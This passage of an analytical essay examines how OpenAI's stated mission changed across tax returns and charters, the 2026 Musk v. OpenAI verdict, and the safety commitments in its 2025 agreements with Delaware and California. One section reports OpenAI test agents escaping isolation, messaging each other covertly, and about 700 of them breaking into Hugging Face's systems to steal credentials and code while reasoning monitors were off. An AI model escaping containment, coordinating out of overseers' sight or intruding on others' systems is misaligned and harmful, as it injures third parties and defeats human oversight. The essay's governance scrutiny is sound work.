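| April 2023 | Investors' agreement: ensure "safe" AGI is developed and benefits all | Part of the mission | 2023: build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
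| October 2025 | Company's certificate: ensure AGI benefits all of humanity | Separate provision on directors' decisions | 2024, signed in November 2025: ensure AGI benefits all of humanity |

The mission lines in OpenAI's IRS returns differ most clearly from the Charter and the certificate in the technology they name. After publishing the Charter, OpenAI filed seven returns, for 2017 to 2023, whose mission lines did not mention AGI. It signed the 2017 return about seven months after the Charter. At least four of the seven, and probably five, were filed after AGI became part of the nonprofit's legal purpose.

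Until the return for 2024, OpenAI also made firmer statements about safety in its tax returns than in its certificate, which is more binding. The returns' mission lines included "safe AI technology" every year, while the certificate either omitted safety or treated it as optional. After OpenAI removed those words, the return was no firmer on safety than the certificate's main clause.

### Correction or retreat

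The certificate is the best evidence that OpenAI was correcting its return. The IRS asks for a mission that the governing body has adopted. The directors, as the nonprofit's members, vote on amendments to the certificate, so the AGI sentence should have had their formal approval since April 2020. They may never have voted on the other wordings. If so, the mission in the 2024 return fits the IRS's request better than those in the previous four returns.

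The mismatch had also misled people. In January 2024 Public Citizen wrote to California's attorney general that OpenAI had registered with the "express purpose" of advancing digital intelligence, and urged him to investigate whether to seek OpenAI's dissolution. Public Citizen quoted the 2017 registration accurately, but OpenAI had amended its legal purpose almost four years before the letter.

By 2025 OpenAI had a further reason to use one text everywhere, because it was telling a judge and two attorneys general that it had only ever had one mission. A tax return signed that November with a different mission would have been awkward. In a court filing that April, OpenAI stated that it had had "one mission" since 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. In a letter to California's attorney general in May, OpenAI (2025) traced the same mission back to its founders. *Our structure*, a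 page on OpenAI's website, also presents the sentence as the mission of the nonprofit founded in 2015.

That claim is true at most of the founders' aims. Altman wrote about general AI in June 2015, and in November Musk wanted a focus on "the positive advent of strong AI distributed widely to humanity". "Strong AI" is an older term for much the same thing. But neither the 2015 certificate nor the 2017 registration mentions AGI, so OpenAI adopted the sentence later.

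The evidence that OpenAI was retreating from safety begins with its return for 2021. OpenAI submitted that return in November 2022, four years after the Charter and two years after the amended certificate, and rewrote most of its mission lines for it. It could have used the AGI sentence, but it wrote a new text instead and added "safely" a year later. This makes it harder to dismiss the old mission lines as text that nobody had reviewed since 2015.

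OpenAI also had more than one familiar wording to choose from when it made the change. It had put "safe" into the mission in 2019 and again in 2023, and in the May 2025 letter it referred at one point to its mission of "developing safe AGI". The certificate made the short sentence the best-established version, but OpenAI could have added a few words on safety to the return without contradicting anything it had told the courts or the states.

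The timing adds to the suspicion. Ebrahim (2026) notes that because the IRS makes the returns public, nonprofits have come to use them to signal their missions. The return was also the only document in which OpenAI restated its mission every year. Altman signed the version without "safely" three weeks after Delaware's attorney general finished a review that had lasted over a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Ten people who had worked at OpenAI and three Nobel laureates had signed the open letter from Not for Private Gain that April, and Musk's lawsuit was heading for trial.

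But OpenAI used this sentence openly, during a period of intense scrutiny that was a bad time to hide anything. It appeared in both the agreement with California and Taylor's announcement. OpenAI's critics relied on it too. Not for Private Gain based its case against the original restructuring plan on the one-sentence purpose, and elsewhere in the letter paraphrased it as "safely developing AGI for the benefit of humanity". These critics were trying hard to hold OpenAI to its purpose, and they evidently thought the sentence included safety.

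OpenAI has made the same claim in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which quotes the mission and concludes that safety is "core to our mission". It defines safety as the practice of enabling AI's benefits by reducing its harms. This is looser than the ordinary meaning, since a company could accept a serious risk and still call its work on reducing that risk safety. When the mission only implies safety, OpenAI has more freedom to decide what safety means.

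On this evidence, correction better explains the words OpenAI chose, and the old safety phrase it left in the program description supports this explanation. Correction does not explain why OpenAI waited until 2025. The most likely reason is that the restructuring and the litigation had made its lawyers care about consistency. The loss of the safety wording was still real, since OpenAI could have fixed the mismatch years earlier by putting safety into the main clause of the certificate instead.

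### Musk v. OpenAI

In April and May 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, tried Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the nonprofit's founding mission and enriching themselves. The court might therefore have had to decide whether what OpenAI's founders wrote and told donors created a duty that a donor could enforce.

On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They ruled only on whether he had filed within the three-year limit, not on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, their unanimous verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to make the decision. She accepted the verdict the same day and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding,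 Michigan Public (2026) reported. She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely.

Gonzalez Rogers had refused to end the case on this ground before the trial. Daily Journal reported that Musk had offered a different account of events that put his claims inside the three years. The jury therefore had to decide whose timeline to believe, and once it rejected Musk's, it did not need to consider the mission.

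On the mission, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk had "come nowhere close" to showing that his donations came with conditions strong enough to last forever, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury did not decide that question. After the verdict, another defense lawyer, Savitt, said it was a fact that OpenAI is a "mission-driven organization", but the jury had not found that. Musk said that he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. Even if the dismissal stands, it leaves open whether an attorney general could enforce the same statements.

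The press reports do not show whether either side used the tax returns as evidence. Musk's lawyer Steve Molo opened by quoting what he called OpenAI's original mission statement, including the phrase "unconstrained by the need for a financial return", according to Courthouse News. OpenAI used almost the same words on its returns until 2023, but Molo could have taken them from its December 2015 founding announcement, where they first appeared. Field describes the early exhibits as emails, photographs and corporate documents. They include the certificate of incorporation, dated 2015 but with what is probably the 2020 statement of purpose.

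## The safety duties in the October 2025 agreements with Delaware and California

With Musk's case dismissed, the attorneys general of California and Delaware are best placed to hold OpenAI to its mission. In October 2025, both obtained written safety commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing its restructuring. These commitments are much more detailed than anything OpenAI has written on a tax return, and it can't drop them by rewording its next return.

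### The restructuring of October 28, 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its for-profit company run the whole business and the nonprofit become a separate charity for causes such as health care, education and science. Jennings had begun a review two months earlier, after news of the plan to convert, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she and Bonta then pressed OpenAI, which announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

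When the deal closed, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group PBC and Microsoft held 27 percent. Employees and other investors held about 47 percent, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The foundation's share has probably fallen since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money, the foundation now owns about 22 percent.

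The foundation's control comes from its special shares, called Class N, and not from the size of this stake. Not for Private Gain explained in November 2025 that only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, but that other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If every ordinary share carried one vote and the foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, the motion would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes.

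The nonprofit still has less control than it had before. Under the old structure, it managed the for-profit business, and the mission ranked above profit in every decision. It had also reserved the right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it. Since the restructuring, the mission comes first only in decisions about safety and security, and the nonprofit no longer has the special right over AGI.

### Who made the promises

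California's memorandum is a signed contract, while Delaware's Statement of No Objection records the commitments Jennings required before she would let the deal proceed. The safety terms are nearly the same, and Not For Private Gain matches each one in California's document to a numbered paragraph in Delaware's. The main differences concern California's wish to keep OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in the state.

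The nonprofit is the only OpenAI party to the memorandum, although many of the terms describe what the company will do. If the company broke one of those terms, Bonta's clearest case would be against the nonprofit, which promised that the company would comply and can replace the company's directors.

Very few people can enforce these promises, although they are meant to benefit everyone. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and Jennings's office identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". She therefore represents a ChatGPT user in Brazil, for example, but that user would have to rely on her to go to court.

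The memorandum sets no fines. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply. If OpenAI withheld important facts, Bonta could argue that his agreement not to object no longer holds. Reversing the restructuring would be very difficult now that investors have put in more than $100 billion.

| Commitment to California | Who has to carry it out | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only the mission on safety and security | The company's directors | Amendment of the company's certificate, with California's consent |
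| Oversee safety practices, with power to halt releases | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Decision of the nonprofit's board, after notice to California |
| Keep the committee's chair off the company's board | The nonprofit | New agreement with California |
| Give notice before consenting to a new company mission | The nonprofit | New agreement with California |
| Keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and others | The nonprofit and its subsidiaries | New agreement with California |
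| Report publicly on progress toward the mission | The company | New agreement with California |

### What directors may consider

OpenAI's agreements require the company's directors to decide safety and security questions by the mission alone, disregarding what shareholders stand to gain or lose and "any other interest". Directors would usually balance public benefit against shareholders' interests. Before the deal closed, OpenAI had described a weaker rule, under which the mission would always guide safety decisions. That rule would have let directors also give some weight to the share price.

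Suppose testers find that a new model gives criminals real help breaking into hospital computers, and that fixing it would take two months and cost the company $500 million in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore the shareholders' loss.

A director could still reach the same decision by arguing that the $500 million would pay for research that the mission requires, or that delay would let a less careful rival get ahead. Both arguments are about the mission, so the rule seems to permit them. The foundation's wealth makes the rule harder to enforce, because a higher share price gives the foundation more to spend on curing diseases, which it counts as part of the mission. The rule will therefore exclude openly commercial reasoning more reliably than commercial reasoning put in charitable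 terms.

The rule's scope is also uncertain. The agreements do not define "safety and security issues", except to say that they include everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. The rule plainly covers testing a model for dangerous abilities, but it might not cover lobbying against a safety law. Not for Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover such lobbying. OpenAI has not publicly explained which activities it considers covered.

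The safety rule is part of the company's certificate of incorporation. The nonprofit must approve any amendment to the article that states the company's mission, and any amendment that would disproportionately harm the Class N shares. The memorandum does not identify the article that contains the safety rule. If the rule is not in the mission article, the company might claim it could weaken the rule without the nonprofit's approval. Removing the rule would still break the promise to California that the certificate contains such a rule.

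### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee is part of the nonprofit's board and oversees safety practices across the enterprise, in both developing and deploying models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

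That approval right goes well beyond advice, but the public cannot tell how far it extends. According to the California Attorney General, it follows the practice from before the restructuring, and the committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract, though California is entitled to a copy of the contract and of any important amendment.

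The agreements give the committee the power to halt a release, but they do not list any circumstances in which it must. The committee could therefore approve every model for ten years without breaching that term. To challenge its approvals, an attorney general would have to show that committee members had failed in their duties of loyalty and care to the nonprofit, for example by approving a model they knew to be dangerous because a launch would please investors. That would be difficult to prove without internal messages or minutes.

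The chair must be a director of the nonprofit and not of the company, but the other members may sit on both boards. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, was chair when the restructuring closed and still is. He may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety and security. He therefore sees the commercial plans but has no duty to the company's shareholders.

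The nonprofit's board could reduce the committee's authority. It would have to notify California before any material change, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period and does not give Bonta a veto.

### Notice and changes to the mission

The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit, and it cannot change its own without the nonprofit's written approval. Before giving approval, the nonprofit must send California the 21 days' notice described earlier. The notice counts as filed only if it includes all the material facts, so a vague letter would not start the 21-day period. Bonta can hire experts to examine the proposal and charge their reasonable costs to the nonprofit.

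The notice requirement mainly ensures that an attorney general learns of a new mission in advance. OpenAI does not need the attorney general's consent, so one who opposed the change would have about three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court.

The nonprofit's mission has less explicit protection. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the mission in the nonprofit's certificate "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which most naturally describes the mission on the day of the deal. A change to the company's mission requires 21 days' notice to California, but a change to the nonprofit's does not. The two missions have to match, though, so a change to the nonprofit's should lead to a change to the company's, which would require notice.

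The nonprofit could also give up its Class N shares, a decision the memorandum leaves to its board. The nonprofit would then lose its control over appointments and its approval rights. This would presumably count as a change of control, which also requires notice. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit will keep these shares and powers if the company sells stock to the public. OpenAI's finance chief has told employees that the company will do so in 2027 or sooner.

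### What the agreements put in place of "safely"

The word "safely" in the mission statement described a result, while most of the safety terms in the agreements describe a procedure. If the committee reviewed a model thoroughly and approved it in good faith, and the model then caused a disaster, everyone could still have complied with the agreements, even though the model had not benefited humanity safely. The company could also break the agreements without making anyone less safe, by releasing a harmless model without the required approval.

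The procedures are more useful to an enforcer than the mission's wording. A judge can find out whether the committee had the power to stop a release, whether its chair sat on the wrong board, or whether a notice arrived on time. To decide whether AI "safely benefits humanity", the judge would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The agreements do not define "safe" or set a level of danger at which a release must stop, so they too leave that decision to OpenAI.

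Jennings's office described the nonprofit's mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI in its press release announcing the agreement. The certificate lists support for safe development only as something the nonprofit may do, so her office treated an optional activity as part of the purpose. The press release does not bind a court, but OpenAI would now have trouble arguing to Delaware that safety is outside its mission.

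The agreements also cover products that the mission sentence, with its reference to AGI, arguably does not. OpenAI promised to continue "to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" in developing and deploying both AI and AGI. This seems closer to the old phrase "responsibly deploy" than anything on the 2024 return. But the promise is weak, because almost any measure would satisfy it. OpenAI has introduced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Florida's attorney general has sued the company over harm to the state's residents. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "partially compliant" with this term.

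### Financial return and wide distribution

The agreements partly replace the clause on financial return. On safety and security, the company's directors must disregard shareholders' profits, which is a firmer requirement than the old description of a charity "unconstrained" by the need for profit. On other matters, such as prices, advertising or which products to build first, the directors can take profit into account.

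Ebrahim objects that the board of a public benefit corporation decides for itself how to weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. He is right about most of OpenAI's business. The agreements rule out such weighing on safety and security, as he acknowledges, but the directors still decide what the mission requires. His criticism is therefore strongest on commercial questions that affect the public but aren't obviously about safety, such as who can afford the best models.

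OpenAI also removed the cap on investors' profits, so the nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the cap. Transformer reported that all shareholders now hold regular equity. In exchange, the foundation received its stake and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not for Private Gain warned that the warrant could lead the foundation to favor speed when caution would be better for the public. The worry is reasonable because the foundation's board also appoints the committee that can delay a model's release.

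Nothing in the agreements replaces the promise that benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The mission refers to all of humanity. The company must publish the Charter as its guide to carrying out the mission, and the Charter includes a principle on broadly distributed benefits. Neither the mission nor the Charter requires an even distribution. The memorandum is more specific about jobs and tax revenue in California than about people in the rest of the world.

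OpenAI has made broader promises elsewhere. When the restructuring closed, Taylor announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience". OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that everyone should have the chance of "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", and that it wanted to give every person on Earth a personal AGI. OpenAI can revise these policies, and the $25 billion does not appear in the memorandum. The foundation must spend its money in line with its charitable purpose, so gifts from its stake may be the most enforceable way to share the benefits, but no term sets a date or a minimum amount.

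### How the nonprofit used its powers in 2026

The best evidence that the committee can restrain the company is Kolter's testimony in Musk's trial. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback. His testimony shows that the committee can delay models, but not which ones it delayed, for how long or why.

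Two months later, on July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain compiled the following timeline from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. Starting on May 12, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board. On June 27, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

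About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

Not For Private Gain regards the decisions to continue and resume testing as safety decisions that the agreements cover. It rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. The incident does not establish a breach of that duty, because the duty applies to the company's directors and the committee, and employees seem to have made most of the known decisions. A bad decision is also not necessarily made for commercial reasons.

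The incident is better evidence about the committee's oversight than about its power to halt a release, which would not have helped because the models were still in testing. The committee is also responsible for safety practices during development. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Either the committee lacked information it needed to do its job, or its members will have to explain why testing continued. California's attorney general is investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website on which critics graded the company a year after the deal.

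The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, is also out of date. It calls for a review at least once a year, but OpenAI last updated it in April 2025. It does not mention the committee's right to stop a release that meets the risk thresholds. It also set no safeguards for models at the "critical" level of danger, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have reached it in hacking. OpenAI paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until they met stricter security requirements, and promised to revise the framework. The pause counts in OpenAI's favor because it held back valuable work, but OpenAI was still writing the rules when it already needed them.

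#### Staff and independence

The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive in September 2026. The agreements require the company to provide, without charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable, so a shortage of staff would be hard to blame on the company alone.

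Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of work differently at the trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer may not reflect his full view of the nonprofit's role, but it is an odd description of a charity whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

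Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee themselves. The agreements gave the nonprofit a year to add a second director who serves only on its board, and in a September assessment, Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI for not having named one. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

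Christiano is unusually critical of the AI industry for a board appointee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior they can verify. The foundation said of the appointment that its governance is better with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The appointment is a fair reply to the charge that the committee lacks expertise and independence, but it came after the Hugging Face incident, and nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

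Directors' business ties add to the concern. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors serving before Christiano's appointment had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. When the deal was announced, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest", LAist reported.

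In May 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and lists Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo as Cerebras shareholders. Buying chips is not clearly a safety decision, so the strict rule on considering only the mission may not apply. The nonprofit's directors would still owe their ordinary duty of loyalty.

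Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with five of the 20 terms it examined and presumed compliance with eight more, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three "potentially noncompliant": the duty to consider only the mission on safety matters, the provision of staff and resources, and the independence of the company's directors. The group opposed the restructuring, so its judgments are not neutral, but it credits the committee for its delays and identifies the points on which it lacks evidence. When the new structure took effect, Taylor called it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry." The committee's formal powers give that claim some support, but the 2026 record gives it less, mainly because so little of the committee's work is public.

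### The report on progress toward the mission

The company promised fully public reports, at least once a year, that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". It does not appear to have published the first by early December 2026. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, but the company completed its first year under the new structure on October 28, so the report is late on the most natural reading. OpenAI could answer that it can only report on a full year after the year ends, as it does in its tax returns.

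The promise does not mention safety or specify what a report must contain. Ebrahim similarly complains that the boards of public benefit corporations choose which benefits and harms to disclose. OpenAI could limit its first report to the number of ChatGPT users and its foundation's grants, and still claim to have met the requirement.

Not For Private Gain asked for more information, including OpenAI's definition of "safety and security", the dates and reasons for the committee's delays, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack, and its staff numbers and budget. It also asked whether OpenAI still stands by the Charter's pledge to stop competing with a safer project, and what OpenAI has done to prepare to do so. California can ask the same questions of the company's senior executives, who must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Neither side has published anything about those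 meetings.
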